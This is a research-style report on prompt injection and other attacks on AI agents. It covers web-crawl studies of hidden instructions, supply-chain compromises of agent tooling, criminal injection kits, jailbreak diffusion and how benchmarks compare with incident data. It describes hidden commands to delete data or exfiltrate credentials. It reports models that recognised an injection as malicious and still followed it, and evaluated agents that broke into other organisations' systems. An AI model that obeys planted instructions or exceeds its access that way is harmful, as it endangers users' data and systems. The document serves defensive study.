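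The rarer injections are more worrying for a company that runs an agent. The researchers found 157 injections, on 24 hosts, that contained commands such as one to delete a database. Commands and attempts at data theft were mostly suited to customer support agents, which may have access to customers' records. Another 48 injections, on 23 hosts, promoted a job candidate. A public crawl would miss most CVs, so this number is a poor guide to how often applicants try it.

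### Where the instructions were and how long they lasted

About half of the injections, 7,887, were in HTTP headers. Others were in programmers' comments, in a page's metadata, or in the structured data that sites provide for search engines. Altogether, about 70% were in places that a browser never displays, so an assistant that receives only the displayed text of a page won't receive them. A developer can avoid about half of the known injections by not passing headers to the model.

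The remaining 4,608 were in ordinary parts of the page. When the researchers loaded these pages in January 2026, styling hid 2,703 of the injections and 236 were visible. The rest had disappeared or were on pages that wouldn't load. The most common way of hiding text was to give it nearly the same colour as the background. The researchers counted text as hidden if its contrast was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text, so some of it may have been faint but readable.

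To find out how long injections last, the researchers looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Among pages with a copy from the right date, 93% already contained an injection three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier. This method favours long-lasting injections because they are more likely to be present when a page is crawled. Injections appeared less durable when followed forwards in time. About a third of those in ordinary parts of the page had gone by January 2026, often because a job advert had closed or a form had changed.

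Many injections also used the same wording. The researchers grouped texts that shared most of their words and found 363 templates, of which 54 accounted for 95% of the injections. The most common template, a request for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts. A request for a story appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Another template appeared on 1,019 pages across 1,018 hosts, which suggests a single operator or shared software. Even a count of hosts can therefore overstate the number of people involved.

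### Whether models followed them

The researchers then took 100 different injections, each with the page it came from, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. They gave each model every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials, and checked every response by hand.

| What the model received | Followed the injection | Failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the page's code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
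| The page's HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| A structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The server's full response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models followed injections most often, in 8% of their plain-text trials. The other groups, which included closed models such as OpenAI's GPT, did so in 2.4% to 3.4% of theirs. Khodayari and colleagues think a page's structure helps because it shows the model that the text was hidden. In plain text, an instruction that was written in white letters looks the same as any other sentence.

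Some trials failed because long pages of code exceeded what some models could process, which explains part of the difference. Excluding the failed trials raises the rates to only about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for full responses. This correction is probably too small, because the small models, which complied most often, also failed most often.

A second problem, which is harder to correct, is that the percentages combine how often a format delivers the injection with how often the model follows it. Removing a page's code also removes its headers, and a snapshot of the displayed page may leave out some hidden text, so in those trials the model may have had no instruction to follow. The combined figure is useful to a team choosing a format, but less useful as a measure of how well the models resist injections that reach them.

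The closed models pointed out the injection in 25% of their trials, compared with 5% for small models. But in six trials, a model identified the instruction as malicious and still followed it, for example by switching to German.

These low rates come from a simple task and fixed text that nobody had adapted to the model. They don't measure what would happen with an agent that can spend money or delete files, or with an attacker who rewrites the instruction after each failure. A team can get a more relevant figure by running a sample of the templates through its own product, in the format its model receives, and recording any action the agent attempts.

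### Google's scan of the same archive

Google also searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, which adds 2 to 3 billion pages in a typical month. Software first looked for well-known phrases. Google's Gemini model then classified the suspicious text by its intent and by whether it was out of place on the page, which helped separate real injections from articles about them. People then reviewed the results.

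Most of what Google found fell into six groups:

- pranks, such as an invisible instruction to change the assistant's tone
- guidance meant to improve AI summaries of the page
- attempts to make assistants recommend a business
- attempts to keep AI agents away, including one that lured them to a page that never finishes loading
- attempts to steal data
- attempts to destroy data, such as by deleting the files on a user's computer.

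Google considers only the last two groups malicious, and describes most of the authors as individuals running experiments or playing pranks. It did not find significant numbers of advanced attacks, such as the prompts for stealing data that security researchers published in 2025.

Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, which Google takes as a sign of growing interest. Google published the percentage without the counts, and an increase from 25 to 33 would give the same figure. The results from Khodayari and colleagues also show that one operator can easily add the same text to hundreds of pages, so detections can increase without more attackers being involved.

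### What a search for known phrases misses

The two studies broadly agree, but they share an archive and a method. Both mainly found the kinds of injection they searched for. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of their injections directly told the model to abandon its task. Many of their search phrases contain that instruction, so the 99% partly reflects the search. The 54 templates also partly reflect the search, because searching for known phrases is most likely to find wording that many people have copied. A hidden sentence that describes a product as the best available might match none of the 3,963 phrases.

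Google's failure to find advanced attacks has the same weakness, since a skilled attacker has good reason to avoid well-known phrases. Google acknowledges that it may have missed attacks with uncommon wording. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound and say it may leave out injections in other languages, in disguised text or in images.

Other searches have found attacks with more obviously criminal aims. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, written for agents that can spend money. Forcepoint's search also relied partly on known phrases. It found the same templates on several domains and suspects that the attackers used organised tools, although neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. In July 2026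 the security company Zscaler reported websites with hidden text that pushed agents towards cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*).

A web crawl also can't find text that a server sends only to certain visitors. In December 2026, the Chinese provider Alibaba Cloud admitted that its service had answered some requests from users' AI agents with instructions for the agents. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the service used these instructions to request the computer's login name, its public IP address and the instructions the agent was already working under. The company described this as a measure against automated abuse and said it would stop.

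The developer who discovered the text could trigger it only by sending the exact string that identifies Alibaba's own tool, so neither web scan would have found it. The Hacker News found no evidence that any agent had handed over the data, and another user could not reproduce the behaviour. Still, the case shows that a team should treat replies from its suppliers as untrusted text.

To find injections that the phrases miss, looking for hidden text, whatever its wording, is more practical than checking random web pages by hand. At 8 injections per million pages, a reviewer would have to read about 124,000 pages to expect even one of the known kind. About 87% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were invisible to visitors. A team can compare the text its model receives with the text a person would see in the same email, document or page, and review a sample of the differences.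 This would miss visible instructions.

### Attacks through the software around the model

Plug-ins, software libraries and configuration files often have the same access as an agent, and attackers have used all three. An attacker can therefore get the agent's files and passwords without getting the model to disclose them.

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant available as an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025 an attacker got malicious code into version 1.84.0 of the extension, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). The attacker added the code to the project's repository using an access token with broader permissions than necessary, and Amazon's release process automatically included the code in the version it distributed to customers.

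According to the vulnerability record reproduced in Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, the code was meant to call the assistant's command-line tool. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025) reports that the attacker wanted to delete users' files and cloud resources. The attacker therefore planned to use the assistant to delete them.

The attack reached real customers but failed because of a syntax error in the attacker's code, so it doesn't show whether the assistant would have followed the attacker's instructions. A team with a similar product can test this with a harmless command. It should also check what its release tokens allow, since that was the weakness the attacker exploited.

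The LiteLLM attack caused harm without involving a model. LiteLLM is a software library that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two altered versions to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the added code searched computers for passwords, cloud credentials and other keys, and sent them to a web domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through a compromised security scanner called Trivy, which it used when preparing new releases.

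PyPI blocked the two malicious versions of LiteLLM after about 40 minutes and had deleted them by 16:00 UTC, less than five and a half hours after the first upload, according to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). Some victims may never have chosen to install LiteLLM, because other agent software installs it automatically. A model that resisted every prompt injection would not have protected the victims. Customers who used LiteLLM's official packaged version were safe, because it specifies the exact version of every component. GitLab lists the flaw as "embedded malicious code", so an automatic check of vulnerability records could find the bad versions afterwards.

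In a third case, from October 2026, the attackers used text and software together. Many coding agents look for a file called AGENTS.md and follow the instructions in it. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the security company Forever Security found a malicious one, disguised as engineering notes, in a customer's Downloads folder. It contained instructions to install malware and steal the tokens that keep a user logged in.

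Forever Security says it stopped the attack before any meaningful damage. It later reproduced the attack on two widely used agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The company could not determine how the file arrived, but suspects that a compromised website caused the browser to download it. The evidence comes from one company that sells security, though others can repeat its test on the two agents. The company advises against starting an agent in the Downloads folder, which is easy advice to follow.

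Specifying exact versions would protect a customer from an attack like the one on LiteLLM, because earlier versions were clean. This protects less well against a component that was malicious from the start. Ox Security examined 542,207 software components between July and October 2026, including agent skills (packaged instructions for an agent) and servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, 82% of the suspicious MCP servers were malicious in the first version that Ox saw.

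Ox found prompt injection or misleading tool descriptions in 22% of the suspicious MCP servers and 26% of the suspicious skills, so a scanner that looks only for harmful code will miss some of the attacks. None of the suspicious skills ran code during installation, but 44% contained instructions to send data elsewhere. These percentages are shares of the components Ox had already flagged, so they don't measure how likely a newly installed skill is to be malicious.

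Some attackers look for a model they can use for free rather than targeting a company's agent. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service and recorded more than 127,000 requests. Most came from people or programs looking for open models, trying stolen access keys or searching for exposed configuration files. A decoy like this has no legitimate users, so almost every request is suspicious, and the operators can record failed attempts as well as successful ones. But it only attracts attackers who scan widely, so it would miss someone targeting a particular company.

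Summaries of such incidents need careful sorting because they can mix attacks with accidents. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes the three main incidents in OWASP's round-up for the third quarter of 2026. In one, self-spreading malware used the configuration files of AI coding assistants. In the other two, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were evaluating broke into other organisations' systems. Nobody was attacking those agents, so these two cases are accidents.

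### Criminal tools for prompt injection

By mid-2026, criminals could buy software for writing prompt injections. In July, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* described tools advertised on closed forums from about $150 a month. They produced emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. The calendar tool is the most interesting for a tester because some calendars add invitations automatically. An assistant that summarises the user's day could then read the instruction in an invitation even if the user never opened it.

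An advertisement for a tool doesn't show that the tool works. One PDF contained an instruction to send out spreadsheets, but an agent might never read that part of the file. Proofpoint had not seen criminals use hidden instructions regularly or on a large scale. It suspects that they have little reason to change methods while deceiving people still works so well. It cites one clear criminal use, a scam page with hidden text intended to get the page past an AI system that reviews advertisements.

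Evidence published since August points to more interest, but not yet to widespread use. The security company Bitsight followed 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026 and found that mentions of agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP rose by 67% (Help Net Security, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans*, 2026). All discussion of AI on the forums rose by 45%, so the three topics' share of that discussion grew by only about 15%. The 67% figure also combines prompt injection with two broader subjects, and people who mention agents may be using them to attack something else. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), a guide updated in November, still relies on Proofpoint's July findings and repeats that Proofpoint had not established widespread exploitation.

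Criminals already distribute fake tools for agents in large numbers. Bitsight's report describes a campaign with about 7,600 fraudulent code repositories, more than 800 of which were disguised as agent skills or MCP servers. These infected developers who installed them with ordinary malware. On the current evidence, a team whose developers install such tools should start by restricting where they can get them. Soon after, it should test its assistant on hidden text in emails and invitations, because the tools for producing such text are cheap and a test takes little time.

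### How shared jailbreaks spread

People who write jailbreaks often publish them, so researchers can measure how quickly an attack spreads. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023, of which 1,405 were jailbreaks. The prompts came from Reddit, the chat service Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. The researchers grouped jailbreaks with similar wording into families and recorded when each family first appeared on each platform.

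Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. One family took much longer to leave Discord, reaching the websites after 109 days and Reddit after 142. Discord members had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. A company that watched only public websites would have learned of this family more than three months after it appeared on Discord.

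About 91% of families contained fewer than nine prompts. These small families lasted an average of 42 days and appeared on two sources, while the larger ones lasted 208 days and appeared on seven. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% shared only one, while 28 kept revising theirs for more than 100 days. A team with limited time would learn more from following those few accounts than from collecting every new prompt.

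The delays are probably underestimates. Shen and colleagues could record only a jailbreak's first appearance in the places they watched, and they found their six Discord servers through a public directory, so they could not measure any earlier circulation in private groups. The places where new jailbreaks appeared also changed during the study. From September 2023, websites supplied more than 75% of them, so a list of sources that was adequate in the spring would have missed most new jailbreaks by the autumn.

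## How incident collections differ from laboratory benchmarks

Records of shared jailbreaks show when a prompt appeared and how far it spread, but not how often it would work on a particular model. A benchmark can measure that because researchers run the same prompts on every model and score the answers by the same rule. They have to decide in advance what the attacker's target is, how much the attacker knows and what counts as success. Real attackers aren't bound by those assumptions, so a model can do well on a benchmark and still fail against them.

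### The target

Apruzzese and colleagues read all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. They found that 89% covered only deep learning (models built from neural networks) and 63% used images. Only 5% dealt with detecting malware, phishing or network intrusion, although criminals have an obvious motive to evade those detectors. Just 20% included experiments on real machine learning systems, and the rest used benchmarks.

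*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), a newer count, used a language model to extract attacks on language models from 932 papers published since 2023. About 84% of the mentions concerned getting a model to produce content it should refuse. The share of distinct attacks with that aim fell from 92% in late 2023 to 74% in early 2026, while the share that make an agent misuse its tools rose from 5% to 16%. These shares are approximate because the papers came from a database that had no published rules for inclusion and held only 8 of 26 relevant papers that another survey cited.

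Iyer and colleagues then sorted the attacks into a grid of four aims by six kinds of technique and checked which of the 24 cells the main benchmarks test. HarmBench covers four cells, all of them jailbreaks. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test indirect prompt injection against agents, both cover the same two other cells. Together, the three benchmarks cover six cells, or 25% of the grid. This calculation gives every cell equal weight, including five for which the researchers found no attacks. Weighting each cell by its number of attack types raises the coverage to about 80%.

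The benchmarks cover most of the attacks that researchers study, but real attackers may use different ones. None of the benchmarks tests attacks that disrupt a service, for example by making a model generate far more text than it needs to. Yet disrupting the model was the most common aim of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on web pages.

Benchmarks can also cover a single kind of attack narrowly. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, compared six prompt injection vulnerabilities from real systems and identified nine ways such attacks differ. Most of the nine benchmarks they examined covered only a small part of that range. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, reviewed 34 studies of agents that search the web and write reports, and found none that tested a poisoning attack from start to finish on a commercial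 product.

Testing a model without the product around it can miss a weakness. In the deployed systems that Evtimov and colleagues examined, the fault was often in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate didn't fix it.

### What the attacker knows

White-box attacks, which require access to a model's internals, make up 52% of the attack records in *FRAME* (2025), a review of research on attacks against machine learning. Few companies give outsiders that much access. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 practitioners what people outside their company could see, change or submit, and compared the answers with what published attacks require.

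| Assumption in research | What practitioners reported | Match |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker has the model and can submit inputs | 4% allowed both | Poor |
| The attacker can submit inputs and see the outputs | About a third allowed both | Good |
| The victim adapts a model that someone else trained (12 of 32 papers on backdoors) | 48% did this | Good |
| The attacker can alter 10–30% of the training data (13 of 16 papers on poisoning) | Under 11% took that share from public sources; 30% used no public data | Poor |
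| The attacker needs 100–1,000 queries (8 of 11 papers on black-box evasion) | 5% set a limit in that range; 37% allowed no queries and 16% any number | Poor, but see below |

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and later triggers with a chosen pattern in the input. The percentages are shares of all 271 people, including those who skipped the question.

The mismatch on queries is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems with a higher limit or none. On the survey's figures, that attack would stay within the limits of about 24% of systems, compared with 29% for one that needs only 100 queries, so reducing the number from 1,000 to 100 adds few potential targets. Ten of the 40 papers on model theft described attacks that needed more than 100,000 queries, which about 17% of systems would allow.

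Incident collections and laboratory benchmarks probably differ more on training data than they appear to. If a company takes 20% of its data from the web, an attacker can alter 20% of its data only by controlling all of those pages.

Survey respondents described the access their companies intended to give. An attacker can get more access through an employee, a leak or a public copy of the model, as could have happened with the exposed code at Clearview AI. Grosse and colleagues also excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the survey is a weak guide to attacks on chatbots.

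Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, show how generous assumptions can add up in a single paper. The paper they examine describes an attack on software that flags hospital staff who look at patients' records without good reason. The attacker is a nurse or doctor who knows the details of the detection model. In one version, the attacker also knows of roughly 24,700 record accesses in a week, about 30% of the total. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of about 140. Someone with enough technical access to learn the rest could probably bypass the detector entirely.

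Eykholt and colleagues object to the common rule that a defence must withstand an attacker who understands it fully and can query it freely. They think this rule has led researchers to reject useful defences, such as monitoring for suspicious queries, because those defences don't make the model itself harder to fool. But they accept that a company needs a robust model if an attacker arrives with an input that already works. The rule is therefore most useful where attackers can prepare in private, such as on their own copy of an antivirus product.

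### How many tries the attacker gets

Many laboratory attacks work by trial and error, which requires many queries and a clear answer to each one. A spammer on Facebook gets neither, because every post has to pass four layers of defence:

1. **Automation.** Facebook checks whether a script or bot is acting. This applies to reading as well as posting, with or without an account, and it stops attackers who send many queries in a short time.
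2. **Access.** Posting requires an account or an access token (a digital key that lets software act for a user). Facebook checks whether the person obtained it legitimately, since most abuse comes from fake or hijacked accounts.
3. **Activity.** Spammers behave differently from ordinary users. Facebook looks at how fast an account acts, what mix of actions it takes and how it interacts with other people.
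4. **Application.** Only at this stage do models judge the content, looking for nudity or hate speech, for example. Research papers typically attack these models.

Suppose a spammer with a new account alters a banned picture and Facebook blocks the post. The cause could be the picture, the new account or the speed of posting. Facebook doesn't reveal which, so the spammer may wrongly assume it was the picture and spend days altering it. Each layer of Facebook's defences can contain several models and hand-written rules. The layers also exchange information, so an account that looks slightly suspicious at the access layer may face a lower limit on its activity. Facebook may also respond differently to the same input submitted twice.

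Limiting the number of attempts matters because attacks seldom work on the first try. Evtimov and colleagues found this even when the attacker knew every software component and every detail of the model. They recommend that a system stop processing inputs and returning answers after several suspicious attempts.

When researchers do count queries, the total can be a misleading measure of the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 phishing contest, contestants received ten phishing pages and had to change the code without changing how the pages looked. Seven detectors scored each page from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be phishing, and a score below 0.1 counted as an evasion. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, so the organisers ranked them by how many queries they had used. The totals were 320, 343, 608 and 9,982.

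The winners used the fewest queries, but they were a team of two and made their last submission on day 42. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. If everyone had worked every day, the winners would have spent 84 person-days, seven times the third-placed contestant's 12. The real difference was probably smaller, because the winners waited to see how others were doing.

The winners had planned to copy the detectors by sending many queries. When they saw that the leading team had used only a few hundred, they relied on their detailed knowledge of web page code instead. The fourth-placed team seems to have automated its attack, so its 9,982 queries may have taken less human effort than the winners' 320. A defender should therefore consider how much time and expertise an attack takes, as well as how many queries.

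Some benchmarks for language models restrict the attacker more than real conditions do. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) allows the attacker a single prompt and excludes attacks that adapt over a conversation. Real users can keep trying, and some of the accounts that Shen and colleagues followed did so for months. Repeated attempts also matter for defences, since *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that all 12 published defences it retested were vulnerable to stronger attacks.

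### How large the change may be

Benchmarks for image models usually limit how much the attacker can change each pixel. Evtimov and colleagues found that this limit rarely applied to the systems they examined. Attackers who control the pixels can submit a different picture, while others have to alter something in front of the camera, for example by projecting a false stop sign onto the road. That takes equipment and planning, but the change doesn't have to be tiny.

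Physical attacks are also less reliable than digital ones. FRAME reports that digital attacks succeeded more often in every field it covered. When Evtimov and colleagues tested physical attacks on video, the same object fooled the model in some frames but not in others. A high success rate for pixel changes may therefore overstate the danger to a product that gets its input from a camera.

A limit on how many pixels an attacker can change is little help for phishing pages, because removing a logo changes far more pixels than a gradient-based attack does. Researchers can set a more realistic limit by showing altered pages to people, as Yuan and colleagues did.

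### What counts as success

Benchmarks usually count an attack on a classifier as successful if the model gives the wrong label. For jailbreaks, another language model often judges whether the answer breaks a rule. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that such scores don't measure whether an answer would help anyone cause harm. A jailbreak could count as successful even if the model gave useless instructions for making a weapon. Incident databases have the opposite problem, because they record harm and usually leave out attempts that caused none.

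A success rate also applies only to the version of the model that researchers tested. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) told models to keep a key secret, then made 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 kinds of attack. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts and another in 16.1%. Compressing a model to save memory can change the rate even more. One distributor's compressed copy of CodeLlama revealed the key in 58% of attempts, compared with 19% for the full model, but a similarly compressed copy from another source was about as secure as the full model.

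Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Some of the papers used the models for security work rather than attacking them. In 74% of the papers, readers couldn't tell exactly which model the researchers had used, and 47% applied findings from one model to others without enough evidence. A team that relies on a published success rate should repeat the test on the exact model it runs.

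### How cases get into each collection

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) compares the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors with 1,130 entries from the AI Incident Database and 359 papers from four security conferences. The policies set out which flaws outsiders can report and whether the vendor pays for those reports. Only about 320 of the incidents involved vendors in the sample, so the comparison with incidents is based on those.

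Toxic content and false or misleading information accounted for 47% of these incidents, while model theft and adversarial examples made up less than 10%. More than half of the papers dealt with attacks on models, such as adversarial examples, poisoning and model theft. The policies were closer in focus to the papers than to the incidents. Nine of the ten policies that mentioned model theft accepted reports of it, but only one of the seven that mentioned hallucination accepted reports of hallucination.

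The difference between incident collections and laboratory benchmarks doesn't prove that researchers are studying the wrong attacks, because many of the incidents weren't attacks. Piao and colleagues also point out that people who spread misinformation want attention, so journalists can easily find it. The victim of a model theft may never notice it, or may fix the weakness without publicising it.

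Vendors' policies on reporting flaws affect what enters the vulnerability records. The researchers found no channel for reporting flaws at 36% of the vendors, and only 18% of vendors mentioned AI in their policies. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, and eight of those excluded them. Google's reasons were that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. People who find a flaw have little incentive to report it to a company that won't accept it, so vulnerability records probably understate how easy jailbreaks are.

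Expert rankings also differ from incident counts. According to *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), experts ranked prompt injection first among risks to language model applications, but it came twelfth by number of incidents. They ranked misinformation thirteenth, but it came second by incidents. The analysis suggests that defences stop many injections before they cause a public incident. Another possibility is that victims don't recognise the injections.

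Deployed products may be better protected than published research suggests. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) notes that researchers can publish an attack because it exposes a weakness, while companies have little reason to publish the defence that stopped it. Curated test data can instead make defences look more effective than they are. Ji and colleagues, for example, found phishing detectors that were less accurate on real pages than on curated data.

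Sources that seem to agree may share evidence. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) advises testers to start with simple techniques because real attackers are more likely to use them. The advice draws on Microsoft's own tests, but the paper also cites the 100 phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues collected, so the advice isn't fully independent support for their conclusion.

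### What benchmarks do better

Benchmarks allow fair comparisons. MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 tests the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak, so any consistent difference in the answers comes from the jailbreak. Testers can also run it on a model alone and then on the full product to see how much the other defences help. Incident reports don't allow such comparisons because users, attackers and defences usually differ between products.

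Researchers who run a benchmark also know how many attempts they made. A rate of 16.1% in 1,000 attempts has a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points, if the attempts are independent. The gap between the two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo is far too large to be due to chance. By contrast, the number of attempts behind five incident reports about a chatbot is unknown, and could be ten or ten million.

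Laboratory work can also reveal an attack before criminals use it. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, seven years before Google and Microsoft became the first vendors in Piao and colleagues' sample to accept reports of such attacks. In 2019 other researchers showed that carefully chosen text could manipulate a language model's output, well before ChatGPT made jailbreaks popular. A team relying only on incident reports would have had no reason to prepare for either attack.

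The table below shows which questions a team can answer with each kind of evidence.

| Question | Incident collection | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Have real attackers used this method? | Yes, if the report is reliable | No |
| How common is the attack on our product? | Only from our own logs, with random checks for missed attacks | No |
| What harm did it cause? | Often | No |
| Does it get past the whole product? | Yes, for attacks that someone noticed | Only if the test covers the whole product |
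| How often does an attempt succeed? | Rarely, because failed attempts are missing | Yes, under the benchmark's rules |
| Which of two models resists it better? | No | Yes, for the exact versions tested |
| What does the attack cost the attacker? | Sometimes, from advertised prices or court records | Partly; queries are easy to count, but time and skill are not |
| Could an attack that nobody has used work? | No | Yes, if researchers think of it |
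| Would it still work if the attacker adapted to our defence? | Only after an attacker has done so | Only if testers revise the attack |

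## From counts of incidents to priorities

A team that wants to rank attacks has to combine incident counts with test results without counting the same thing twice.

### The selection trap

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose phishers create 1,000 pages in a month. They blur the logo on 700 of them (strategy A), and a detector misses 2% of these. They leave the logo off the other 300 (strategy B), and the detector misses 20% of those.

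| Strategy | Attacks | Missed | Blocked | Share of attacks | Share of misses | Share of blocked pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: blurred logo | 700 | 14 | 686 | 70% | 19% | 74% |
| B: no logo | 300 | 60 | 240 | 30% | 81% | 26% |

B, leaving out the logo, accounts for 30% of the attacks but 81% of the failures (60 of 74). A team that hears about attacks only from customers whose passwords were stolen would conclude that most phishers leave out the logo, while one that counts only blocked pages would put the share at about a quarter.

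The first team could easily make its mistake worse if, after testing the detector, it multiplies its counts of failures by the two miss rates. B would score 60 × 20% = 12 and A would score 14 × 2% = 0.28, so B would look 43 times as serious, but it causes only about four times as many failures. The 60 failures are already 300 attacks multiplied by a 20% miss rate, so multiplying by 20% again counts the miss rate twice. To find the number of attacks, the team should divide the failures by the miss rate.

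### A priority score

A simple score compares the harm that an attack still causes with the cost of fixing it:

$$\text{priority} = \frac{\text{attacks per month} \times \text{miss rate} \times \text{harm per missed attack}}{\text{cost of the fix}}$$

The next table, also with invented numbers, adds strategy C, which uses a QR code in place of a login form. Phishers rarely use this strategy, but they aim it at companies' finance staff, so each missed attack costs ten times as much.

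| Strategy | Attacks | Miss rate | Harm per miss | Monthly harm | Days to fix | Score (harm per day of work) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: blurred logo | 700 | 2% | $500 | $7,000 | 2 | $3,500 |
| B: no logo | 300 | 20% | $500 | $30,000 | 30 | $1,000 |
| C: QR code | 20 | 50% | $5,000 | $50,000 | 40 | $1,250 |

Ranking by number of attacks gives the order A, B, C. Ranking by misses gives B, A, C, and ranking by harm gives C, B, A. The score gives A, C, B, because the fix for blurred logos takes only two days.

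This assumes that each fix stops every miss. If the fix for C stopped only half of C's misses, its score would fall to $625, below B's. The team should also consider how long each fix is likely to last, since phishers will look for ways around it.

Small numbers of attacks make the order less certain. If C's miss rate comes from 10 misses in 20 attacks, the true rate could plausibly be from about 27% to 73%. A stays first throughout that range, but B and C have equal scores when C's miss rate is 40%, so the team can't say which of them should come second.

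### Estimating how many attacks there are

Calculating the score requires the total number of attacks, including those nobody noticed. The obvious way to estimate this is to check a random sample of the pages that the detector passed, but that is slow when attacks are rare. If the 74 missed pages in the first example were among 100,000 passed pages, a random sample of 1,000 would contain fewer than one missed page on average.

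The image-sharing site Pinterest has a similar problem when it measures what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the company's solution in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Its software is more likely to select content that has many views or that a safety model rates as risky. It then corrects for this by giving less weight to the items it was more likely to select.

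An anti-phishing team could check half of the slightly suspicious pages and one in 100 of the others. Each attack it found would count as two in the first group and 100 in the second. The team can't skip the second group, because it contains the attacks that the detector rates least suspicious.

Pinterest has used this method daily for more than a year. Its results correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so counting those reports would have been a poor substitute.

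A language model labels Pinterest's samples for less than a tenth of the cost of human review. But Dobi and colleagues warn that false alarms can make up most of the count when harmful content is rare. If 0.1% of views go to harmful content and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of what it flags is harmless. A team that uses a language model to count prompt injections in its logs will probably have the same problem.

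### What the score leaves out

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised a similar formula that US officials used when deciding how to protect infrastructure from terrorists. One problem is that the factors can be related. For example, a detector may mostly miss well-made pages, which also fool more people. The average harm of all attacks would then be too low. The score above avoids this by using the average harm of the missed attacks.

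Attackers who react to the defence are harder to allow for. Suppose the team fixes B completely, and the phishers behind those 300 pages switch to another strategy. If they all switch to A, 6 of their pages get through each month instead of 60, but if they all switch to C, 150 get through, and the fix has made things worse. Cox recommends predicting the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one. A team can approximate this by recalculating its table for the strategies attackers could most easily adopt next.

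Some published rankings use only part of the score. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) ranks types of programming mistake using 39,080 vulnerability records. It multiplies how often each mistake appears in the records by the average severity of the resulting flaws, after rescaling both from 0 to 1. The rarest mistake therefore scores zero however severe it is. MITRE accepts this because the list is meant to highlight mistakes developers actually make. But the records are of flaws, so a high score doesn't mean attacks are common.

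### How OWASP sorted 6,639 records

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks risks to software built on language models, and companies use it to decide which risks to test for and defend against. Earlier editions relied on expert judgement, but the edition published in August 2026 also used public records of incidents. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, by Kyriakos Lambros and Steve Wilson, who both help lead the project, compares the experts' ranking with one derived from those records.

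Of the 7,714 records collected, 6,639 were usable. The vulnerability databases CVE, GHSA and OSV supplied 6,297 of these, and AIAAIC supplied the other 342. Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) assigned each record to one of 20 risks or to none. The 20 were the ten risks on the previous list, six new candidates and four narrower risks that count towards one of the ten.

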